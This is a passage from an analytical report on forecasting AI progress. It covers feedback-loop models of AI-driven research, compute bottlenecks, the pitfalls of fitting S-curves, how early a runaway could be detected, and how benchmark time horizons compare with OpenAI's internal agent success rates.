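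Growth is hyperbolic if *r* is above 1, as in the 1960 formula, exponential if *r* is exactly 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1. The slowdown in the table occurs because nothing else grows there. Real companies add chips and staff every year, which can keep progress exponential even if *r* is well below 1.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, trace this mathematics back to von Foerster and work through a case with *r* = 1.386, the central estimate of Chan and co-authors. In this case, if software quality starts out growing at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, it becomes infinite in about 17 months. Chan and co-authors treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, and Li and colleagues say their figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The estimate also implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery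 by 2.6, which seems high, since two teams often make the same discovery.

### How large r is

Economists usually estimate *r* from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take the efficiency of algorithms to have tripled each year and assume that research effort did too. That makes *r* equal to 1, which is the dividing line.

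The value of *r* depends on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains that range from 2.5-fold for the first stage of training the largest models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If effort tripled each year, these figures would put *r* at 0.8 and 2.1. Effort is hard to measure too, because companies don't publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models.

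In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill also report estimates on both sides of 1 for three fields of AI, with very large uncertainty. They argue that the data behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise. Agreement between studies isn't very reassuring either, because two of the papers most often cited in favour of an explosion draw heavily on the same estimates, which Tamay Besiroglu and co-authors published in 2024. One of these papers is by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and the other is *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025).

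Ege Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed the methods in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite their work, along with Eth and Davidson's, for the finding that past software progress hasn't been self-sustaining with a fixed number of researchers. This doesn't contradict an *r* above 1, because better software didn't create more researchers in the past. But nobody has measured *r* in a period when AI did the research.

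These estimates suggest that *r* could be above or below 1. Someone who treats 1.4 as established and calculates a date from it is claiming to know much more than the data show.

### Chips, waiting times and human judgement

Critics argue that even if *r* is above 1, the loop will run short of something other than ideas. The obvious candidate is computing power for experiments, since better software doesn't by itself add chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models.

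Economists describe such a bottleneck with a formula that combines two inputs. With equal weights, and with both inputs set to 1 today, it is

speed of progress = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *L* is research labour, *K* is computing power and ρ is how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input holds everything back. If ρ is −0.2 and computing power stays fixed, ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it about ten times as fast. Unlimited labour makes it 32 times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise gives a limit of about 30 for this value of ρ.

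A thirtyfold speed-up would fit a year of progress into twelve days, so this version of the objection rules out unlimited acceleration but still allows an upheaval. With ρ at −1, however, the limit is only a twofold speed-up. Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to estimate how easily labour replaces computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

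The main reply to the bottleneck objection is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that this and other workarounds could keep the loop going. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind, so *K* in the formula rises along with *L*, which removes the limit.

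This reply works only if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Some algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the yearly gain was 2.5-fold at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping at all once companies stopped building bigger models. But researchers may have found ideas that suit large models because they expected ever larger models, in which case they could look for other ideas if they couldn't get more chips. We can't tell from history, because computing power has never stopped growing for long enough to test this.

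Time is another limit. Eth and Davidson note that training a new model from scratch takes months, however clever the researchers are. In Li and colleagues' model, any fixed delay between an improvement and its use in further research keeps growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth is still faster than exponential. If *r* is 1.4 and the delay is three months, the number of doublings achieved eventually grows by 40% every three months. A delay like that would give people only a little more time to react.

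Finally, people may still have to do some of the work. If they have to do a tenth of it and AI does the rest instantly, research becomes at most ten times as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the others to people. The robot can fill many baskets on its first day without speeding up the rest of the harvest.

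Cunningham and colleagues expect such one-sided help to produce growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Before the total reached that limit, the growth rate could rise for a while and look like the start of runaway growth.

The counterargument is that AI keeps taking over tasks that people used to do. If people's share of the work falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the limit on the speedup rises from ten times to a hundred times. How much work remains for people depends mainly on AI's research judgement, which people in the field call "taste". This is hard to test because good and bad choices of project can look alike for months.

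How far a runaway could get before it ended is even less certain, because nobody has measured the limits of software efficiency. In a paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Davidson and Houlden assume that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient after AI takes over AI research, before it reaches those limits. They equate this to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. A loop with *r* above 1 would therefore still produce an S-curve, but with a very large jump in the middle, even at the low end of their range.

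### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so *r* alone can't show whether the present loop feeds itself. Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

*r* × (gain in research effort per gain in capability) × (gain in capability per gain in software efficiency)

If the product is above 1, AI progress keeps speeding up even when companies add no more chips or people. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1, growth eventually slows unless outside inputs keep increasing.

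They set *r* at 1. For the last link, they use the past relationship between computing power and the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double effective research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that the company's models made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, because the staff probably overestimated their gains and because the staff's work is only one input to research.

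A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. At 9% a point, the product of the three links is about 0.56. Each unit of extra progress then leads to another 0.56 units, which lead to 0.32 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 units including the first. If companies keep adding chips and people at a steady pace, software progress could end up more than twice as fast as without the loop and then stay at that speed. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is compatible with such a loop, so it doesn't by itself show that a runaway has begun.

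The conclusion is sensitive to *r*. If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, *r* would be 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and the loop would already sustain itself. But a tenfold gain fits poorly with the rest of the calculation. Combined with the four- to fivefold yearly growth in computing power for training, it should have raised the index by about 24 points a year, but Epoch estimates 14. A threefold yearly gain in algorithms implies about 17, much closer to Epoch's estimate.

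The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from a minor help to writing much of the code, so the latest models may add more per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them called their estimates "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. By mid-2026, the loop was probably getting stronger but not yet self-sustaining.

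One extension of the model makes a runaway more likely by including investment. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. This economic loop could push the total above 1 even if software alone can't, but data centres take time to build, and at some point AI spending would outgrow what the economy can support. Another extension suggests that a runaway could be narrow, because it separates the skills that help with AI research from the skills that matter elsewhere. Improvements to an algorithm are easy to check, because researchers can measure whether the program runs faster. AI could therefore accelerate at optimising its own code, and at mathematics, while its ability to run a hospital department improved at the old pace. Such a loop could meet the formula's condition for a runaway without the broad acceleration that most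 people have in mind.

### How far the comparison with 1960 goes

The world's population never became infinite, but this is weak evidence against a runaway in AI because every hyperbolic forecast fails at its final date, as von Foerster knew. It is more useful to look at how far the feedback loop ran before it broke. Population growth accelerated between about 1700 and 1960, taking the total from about 0.6 billion to 3 billion. The growth rate rose for less than a decade after the article appeared, though the population still more than doubled. An AI feedback loop could break much earlier or much later.

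The case shows that a good fit to past data doesn't guarantee that a formula will keep applying. Von Foerster and colleagues had data from a hundred generations, and the population had stayed close to their curve through several technological revolutions. Their margin of 5.5 years measured how far the data scattered around the formula, not the chance that the formula would stop applying. Dates calculated from *r* have the same weakness and are based on far less data.

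The comparison with population growth is weakest at the link that failed. Population growth slowed because millions of couples wanted smaller families. Copying an AI model takes chips and electricity, and no one has to raise the copies, so this link could hold for AI even though it failed for people. But other links depend on human decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Von Foerster argued that people could choose to prevent doomsday, and they largely did by having fewer children, without a central system to control population.

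## Telling steady growth from a slowdown or a runaway

The population figures available in 1960 gave little indication of when growth would depart from von Foerster's curve, and AI forecasters have the same problem with current trends. Simple arithmetic shows how hard it is to tell in advance when an S-curve will slow down.

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve:

*y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

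Here *L* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the midpoint, where *y* is half of *L*, and *k* is the growth rate far below the ceiling. At any moment the curve grows at the rate

growth rate = *k* × (1 − *y*/*L*)

When *y* is 1% of the ceiling, the curve still grows at 99% of its original rate. The rate falls to 90% of the original when *y* is 10% of the ceiling, and to half at the midpoint. Far below the ceiling, the term in brackets is so close to 1 that the curve is practically exponential.

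The quantities below are invented. They all start at 1 and at first double with every step.

| Step | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 804 | 2,906 | 4,096 |
| 14 | 943 | 6,210 | 16,384 |

After six doublings the two S-curves are only about 5% apart, although one ceiling is ten times the other. An observer whose measurements are off by 10% can't tell which curve they are on, or whether there is a ceiling at all. Having to estimate *k* as well makes this harder, because a slightly different growth rate can hide most of the gap.

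The tenfold difference in ceilings has much less effect on when growth slows. The higher curve reaches its midpoint only 3.3 steps after the lower one. If AI time horizons double every four months, a ceiling ten times higher delays the slowdown by about 13 months.

### How much of the curve a forecaster needs to see

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker used about 35,000 fits to simulated data to test how accurately an S-curve's ceiling can be estimated. They found that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis later put the confidence at 95%, in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007).

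That is fairly accurate, but at the midpoint the growth rate has already halved, so the forecaster learns the ceiling after the slowdown is well under way. The estimate gets much worse with less of the curve. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data stopped before the late part of the curve. When the curve is at 5% of its ceiling, doubling the ceiling changes the current value by about 2.5%, which a 10% measurement error easily hides. METR's measurements are much less accurate than that, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

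These results also assume that the curve is logistic, so that growth starts to slow, very slightly, from the first step. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that growth could instead continue at the full rate until halfway to the ceiling and only then begin to slow. In that case, even infinitely many perfect measurements from the first half would contain no information about the ceiling. Sales of a new product can follow this pattern if its first buyers differ from everyone else, because early sales figures describe only the first buyers. AI progress could too, if models improve at full speed on tasks with checkable answers and slow down only once companies run out of such tasks.

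Fitted S-curves also tend to level off too early and too low. Sandberg and colleagues show that fits to early data tend to put the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Modis warns that a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. He compensates by fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

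Sandberg and colleagues give more serious examples. A paper from July 2020 used a logistic model to predict that COVID-19 would peak that October and infect 14 million people in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Other forecasters have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production kept rising. The forecasters had plenty of data, and an S-curve was a reasonable choice because oil is finite.

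Sandberg and colleagues therefore recommend treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound. An S-curve fitted to AI progress with its midpoint around now is only weak evidence of a plateau, because this method tends to put the midpoint there whether or not growth is slowing.

### A chain of S-curves

S-curves can also follow one another, with a new technology taking off as the old one levels off. Suppose each technology in a series has a ceiling ten times higher than the last and arrives five years later. Every five years, the same pattern of curves repeats at ten times the size, so the total grows tenfold. That growth is exponential, apart from some ripples, even though each technology levels off.

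If nothing follows the latest technology, the total stays near the same line until roughly that technology's midpoint and then flattens. Until then, the record looks practically the same whether or not another breakthrough is coming. Extending the line therefore assumes that the next breakthrough will arrive on time, and past data can help test that assumption only by showing how regularly breakthroughs have arrived.

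For example, if breakthroughs arrive at random, on average once every three years, the chance that none arrives in the next three years is e^(−1), or about 37%. If the record contains no gap that long, the error band around the fitted line will be too narrow.

### An S-curve forecast from February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) applies this idea to METR's time horizons, multiplying technologies together instead of adding them. If three technologies each improve by 20% a year, their product grows by 73% a year. Growth falls to 44% when one of them levels off, and to 20% when a second does.

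Their model has two technologies. One is the base language model. The other is *reasoning*, meaning that developers train a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, as OpenAI did with o1-preview in September 2024. The formula is

time horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

where *base* and *reasoning* are logistic curves that depend on a model's release date, *reasoning* is zero for models without it, and the two *γ*s set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues fitted this to METR's results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The midpoint for base models came out at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. They also fitted a single S-curve to the horizons, with a midpoint at 6 June 2025. METR had tried a single S-curve too and found a midpoint far in the future.

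The fits are less impressive than they first look. The mean squared error was 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues say that comparing their two-part model with METR's curve "is not rigorous", because their model has more parameters. They also fitted the curves by different criteria and judged them all on the data used for fitting.

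The choice of fitting criterion probably explains most of the difference. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a factor-of-two error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve to the horizon in minutes. Predicting 8 minutes for a model with a 4-minute horizon adds 16 to the squared error, while a 10% miss on a model with a 160-minute horizon adds 256. The fit therefore depended almost entirely on the newest models, and it put the curve's midpoint less than six months before the last data point, as expected from the bias that Sandberg and colleagues describe.

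The single S-curve had already failed when the paper appeared. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. This curve's midpoint fell in spring or summer 2025, when METR's horizons for the best models were roughly one and a half to two hours, so its ceiling must have been about three to four hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't in the paper's data, at nearly five hours.

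The two-part model's forecast held only a little longer. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. METR's original trend passed one hour in early 2025 and doubled every seven months, which gives about five hours by July 2026. The model's reasoning component would then have been near its midpoint, so the total could at most about double, to roughly ten hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the 16 hours that METR's tasks could measure reliably, and METR's chart ended with that model in May (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could reportedly finish tasks that take a person a work week.

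These measurements are noisy, and the last one comes from a different test. Still, noise alone is unlikely to explain why three models in a row exceeded the ceiling by growing margins.

The failure does little to test the paper's broader argument. Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. In their model, exponential growth ends when breakthroughs stop, and that could still happen. Either reasoning has a much higher ceiling than they estimated, or something new has already taken over from it, and we can't tell which from the time horizons.

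### Testing curves on later data

Choosing the curve that best fits past data favours complicated curves, because a curve with enough parameters can pass through every point, including the noise. It also lets forecasters easily find support for the future they already expect. The usual remedy is *held-out testing*, in which the forecaster fits each curve to the earlier data only and scores it on the later data. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts use the same idea.

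Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Steady exponential progress is a straight line on each of these scales.

Epoch compared eight curves. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola. The others, which fell in between, were a line with one bend, several curves that steepen gradually, and a pair of separate lines for models with and without reasoning. For the ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and predicted what came later. It then repeatedly added one data point, refitted the curves and predicted again until it ran out of data. Epoch scored the curves mainly by the size of their errors over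 the next six months, a period it had chosen in advance.

On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single line through the data since 2023. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. But several other upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine a growth rate.

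The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fit best. This may be because models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on working under such limits. Or an acceleration might have been hard to detect because the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. If the first explanation is right, the speed-up is narrower than the other three measures suggest. Those consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train their models.

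Held-out testing also has a weakness here, because Epoch's winning pair of lines depends on knowing about the reasoning breakthrough in advance. Nobody could have drawn those lines in June 2024, since the first reasoning model came out that September. They describe what happened well, but we can't use them to predict whether another such jump is coming or whether the current line will flatten first.

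Part of the speed-up in time horizons may also come from how they are measured. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and allowed the relation between a task's length and its difficulty for AI to be curved. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

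GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, just before this easy stretch, so some of its successors' rapid gains probably came from crossing it. The stretch can't explain the growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length beyond 30 minutes. But a change in how difficulty increases with task length can look like a change in the rate of progress.

Direct evidence for hyperbolic growth is thin. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the time horizons of models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. An exponential accounted for 87% of the variation and a hyperbola for 82%. These figures are too close to rule out either curve, especially without held-out data. When the researchers refitted the curves to random resamples of the data, the exponential fit stayed fairly stable, but the date at which the hyperbola reached infinity varied widely. This instability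 is a reason to be very wary of any single date from a hyperbolic fit.

### How early could anyone recognise a runaway?

Even a perfectly informed observer would need time to tell which kind of growth is under way. Li and colleagues calculated how much time, using a simplified model where improvements, or "ideas", arrive one at a time at random moments. If growth is steady, ideas arrive at a constant average rate. In a runaway, each idea multiplies the rate by e^*ℓ*, so a larger *ℓ* means a stronger acceleration.

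The assumptions are very favourable to the observer, who sees every idea as it arrives and knows both the starting rate and *ℓ*. The acceleration, if there is one, begins with the first idea. The observer decides once, after a fixed number of ideas, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a runaway. When *ℓ* is small, the number of ideas needed is about

*n* = 3.19 / *ℓ*^(2/3)

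The exponent comes from how evidence builds up. After *m* ideas, the logarithm of the rate has risen by *mℓ*, and the next waiting time adds evidence proportional to the square of that rise. The total evidence after *n* ideas is therefore proportional to *ℓ*²*n*³. The observer can decide once this total reaches a fixed amount, so the number of ideas needed is proportional to the cube root of 1/*ℓ*². An acceleration one-eighth as strong takes four times as many ideas to detect.

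The amount of warning depends on how large the ideas are. The table shows Li and colleagues' exact results for a runaway that starts at one doubling every 4.5 months and has the feedback strength of about 1.4 discussed in the previous section. The last column is the average time left before the model reaches infinity.

| Each idea improves software by | Ideas needed | Months until the decision | Months left |
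|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer recognises a runaway with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small improvements, but with only days or weeks left if it consists of a few large breakthroughs. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how much a typical research idea improves AI, though the history of reasoning models suggests that at least some ideas bring large improvements.

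Some responses would have to start before there was any proof. Li and colleagues consider a response that takes twelve months to prepare and must have a 95% chance of being ready in time. If each idea is the size of a doubling, people would have to start preparing while software still took at least 5.6 months on average to double. The example in the table starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too late to meet that requirement.

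Real observers have worse data than the one in the model. They see product releases and test scores, not individual ideas, and they don't know the starting rate. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that an unknown starting rate raises the number of ideas needed by about 60%. Real observers also don't know when an acceleration might begin, and every time they repeat the test they risk another false alarm. If *ℓ* could be arbitrarily small, no test with a fixed number of ideas would be reliable, because a very weak acceleration looks just like none. But they can look at things the model leaves out, such as how much of its research a company has handed over to AI and how much computing power it has added, which are probably more useful than a few more data points.

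### What the next year of data would have to show

Writing down each hypothesis's predictions before the data arrive is a simple form of held-out testing. The table lists predictions for 2027 in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first two rows follow from the report's definitions, and the last two are illustrations. The time-horizon column converts points using the rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the 80% horizon.

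| Hypothesis | January–June 2027 | July–December 2027 | 80% time horizon over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 3.5 | 3.5 | × 2.6 |
| Slow effects or fast effects | 7 | 7 | × 7 |
| One step up, then steady | 10 | 10 | × 16 |
| Runaway | 10 | 14 | × 28 |

We can't learn much from a single model about whether progress is steady, slowing or running away. Todd calculated that, on Anthropic's internal index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in only two. At 14 points a year, that put it four or five points ahead of schedule. That lead is larger than the gap between the first two rows of the table after half a year (3.5 points) but smaller than the gap after a full year (7 points).

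To support the plateau hypothesis, the best new models from several companies would have to fall about 7 points short over the whole year. This would be weaker evidence if companies were withholding their best models, because public scores could then flatten while the technology kept improving.

A runaway is harder to confirm. It looks the same as a one-off step to a faster pace until June, and the four-point difference after that is about as large as one unusual model could produce. A year of index scores could therefore be good evidence against a plateau but still not distinguish a runaway from a one-off step. Distinguishing them would probably require gains that keep rising for at least two or three half-years, at more than one company. If the gains also rose on tests like WeirdML V2, it would be harder to argue that companies had merely trained for the benchmarks.

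An upward bend in time horizons wouldn't be enough on its own to show that AI is speeding up AI research. Todd describes a common view that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should soon manage several months. Horizons could then grow faster than exponentially even if AI contributed nothing to research. A commenter on his post objected that a junior programmer who can complete a task of several weeks can't automatically run a project of several years. If the objection is right, an upward bend would be a better sign of a feedback loop, though larger training runs could also cause the bend.

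Todd also suggests watching the price of renting AI chips. If AI workers become much more valuable, companies should bid up the price of the chips that run them. Rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. The rise fits a runaway, but ordinary demand for coding assistants could have had the same effect, so the price is more useful as a check on the other evidence than as proof.

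The slow-effects and fast-effects hypotheses share a row because they predict the same scores. Telling them apart requires looking at how people and firms use the models.

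## From test scores to changes in the world

Many forecasts skip the steps between a rising test score and a changed economy. AI models have to do as well on real tasks as on test tasks. They have to handle enough of those tasks to do a whole job, or at least to change it. Firms then have to turn the saved time into more or cheaper products, and enough firms have to do so for the whole economy to grow faster. Part of the gain can be lost at each step.

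### Test tasks and real tasks

METR originally chose tasks that a computer could score automatically, which leaves out much of ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of other differences. In the tests, an AI model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it seldom has to be careful with a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the whole attempt. Lee adds that people in real workplaces may not know which task needs doing, may change their goals halfway through, and may disagree about whether the result is good.

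On the more open-ended tasks in METR's test of November 2026, AI models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Progress in programming, where a computer can check each answer, may therefore carry over only partly to work that requires judgement.

Success on real tasks has risen along with scores on METR's benchmark, although from a much lower level. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers.

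### AI agents at work inside OpenAI

The most detailed public figures on real tasks come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026. OpenAI researchers hand much of their work to coding agents, AI programs that write and run code without step-by-step instructions. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

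In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a human would need and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This probably overstates the agents' success rate, since companies can most easily train agents for tasks whose outcome is easy to judge. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI updated the method for November and reported tasks that agents completed on their own, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

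Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's November report and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models in | 29% |
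| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of work, monitoring and code for running finished models, and monitoring grows from 20% of the tasks to 60%. The overall success rate then rises from 36% to 57%, even though the agents are no better at either. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its gains.

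The bias could also be in the opposite direction. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were giving agents more high-level and longer tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement if those tasks are harder. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of this problem. The agents very likely did get better, but we can't tell whether their success rate on a fixed set of tasks would have doubled.

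### More agents, similar growth

OpenAI's use of agents grew much faster than the agents' success rates. Between May and October, the agents' average running time rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September. One researcher in ten used at least about $23,000 worth a day.

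The company's models came nowhere near improving eleven times as fast. OpenAI's internal index rose only 17% faster than Epoch's (16.4 points a year since August 2025, against 14). Even that difference may not be real, because OpenAI's index combines public tests with the company's own, and OpenAI's models score higher on it than on Epoch's original.

But an average since August 2025 could hide a recent speed-up. Until June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than people there worked. If the index rose at 14 points a year until then and averaged 16.4 over the fifteen months to November, it must have risen at about 21 points a year in the last five months. Research also takes months to show up in a finished model. OpenAI's figure is therefore decent evidence against a large acceleration before the summer of 2026, but little evidence either way about the months since.

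OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large effect, though well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves. Neither figure is a direct measurement, and the 1.7 estimate also assumes that a team's output rises in proportion to its size, which isn't exactly true.

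### Naam's comparison

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses the OpenAI data and similar data from Google to estimate the 80% time horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The models' scores on the Epoch index imply horizons of roughly six and nine hours, 41 and 33 times as long. By Naam's count, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the time horizon on real tasks more than a hundredfold, although its authors had warned that such a gap was possible.

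Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and the agents' tools sometimes break. The adjustment favours the AI, so it makes the gap look smaller. Its size matters a lot, because if a fifth of tasks were impossible for reasons unrelated to the model, even a perfect model would succeed only 80% of the time.

We can make a rough check by fitting METR's formula for the chance of success to OpenAI's published success rates, if we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups of tasks.

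| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | × 2.6 |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | × 1.3 |

The October figure at 80% matches Naam's 16 minutes without any adjustment. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, the figure would be 26 minutes, and if a fifth were, 44 minutes. Even then, the benchmarks would imply a horizon about twelve times as long. Naam says the uncertainty in his adjustments doesn't change his overall conclusions much, and he seems to be right about the size of the gap.

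He also claims that real-work horizons are growing far more slowly than forecast. In this calculation, that is true of the 80% horizon but not the 50% horizon. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the roughly four months on METR's chart, while the 80% horizon would need about a year and a half to double. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones it is fitted to. Both rows depend on just four rounded percentages, and the change in delegated tasks also affects them.

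One explanation for the difference is that agents are getting better at long tasks but still fail at many short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as lacking information about the company's systems. The slower trend matters more to someone who wants to stop checking the agent's work.

### How much of the gap is real?

Part of the gap comes from whose time is being measured. METR's testers were new to each project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as ten hours might therefore take an OpenAI researcher one hour. If OpenAI's estimates describe such an expert, the gap could shrink from 33-fold to as little as 3.3-fold. But OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, so the right correction could be much smaller.

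The benchmark side of the comparison is uncertain as well. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart, for Claude Mythos Preview, was about four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Naam gets 33 times by estimating newer models' horizons from index scores. He is probably right that these models would do better on METR's tasks, but nobody measured the figure he uses.

A common reply to Naam is that exponential growth soon closes even a large gap. Naam himself acknowledges that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. The table shows how long real-work horizons would take to reach the level that benchmarks imply today.

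| Gap today | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 7 months | 9 months | 2.6 years |
| 33-fold | 20 months | 25 months | 7.6 years |
| 100-fold | 27 months | 33 months | 10 years |

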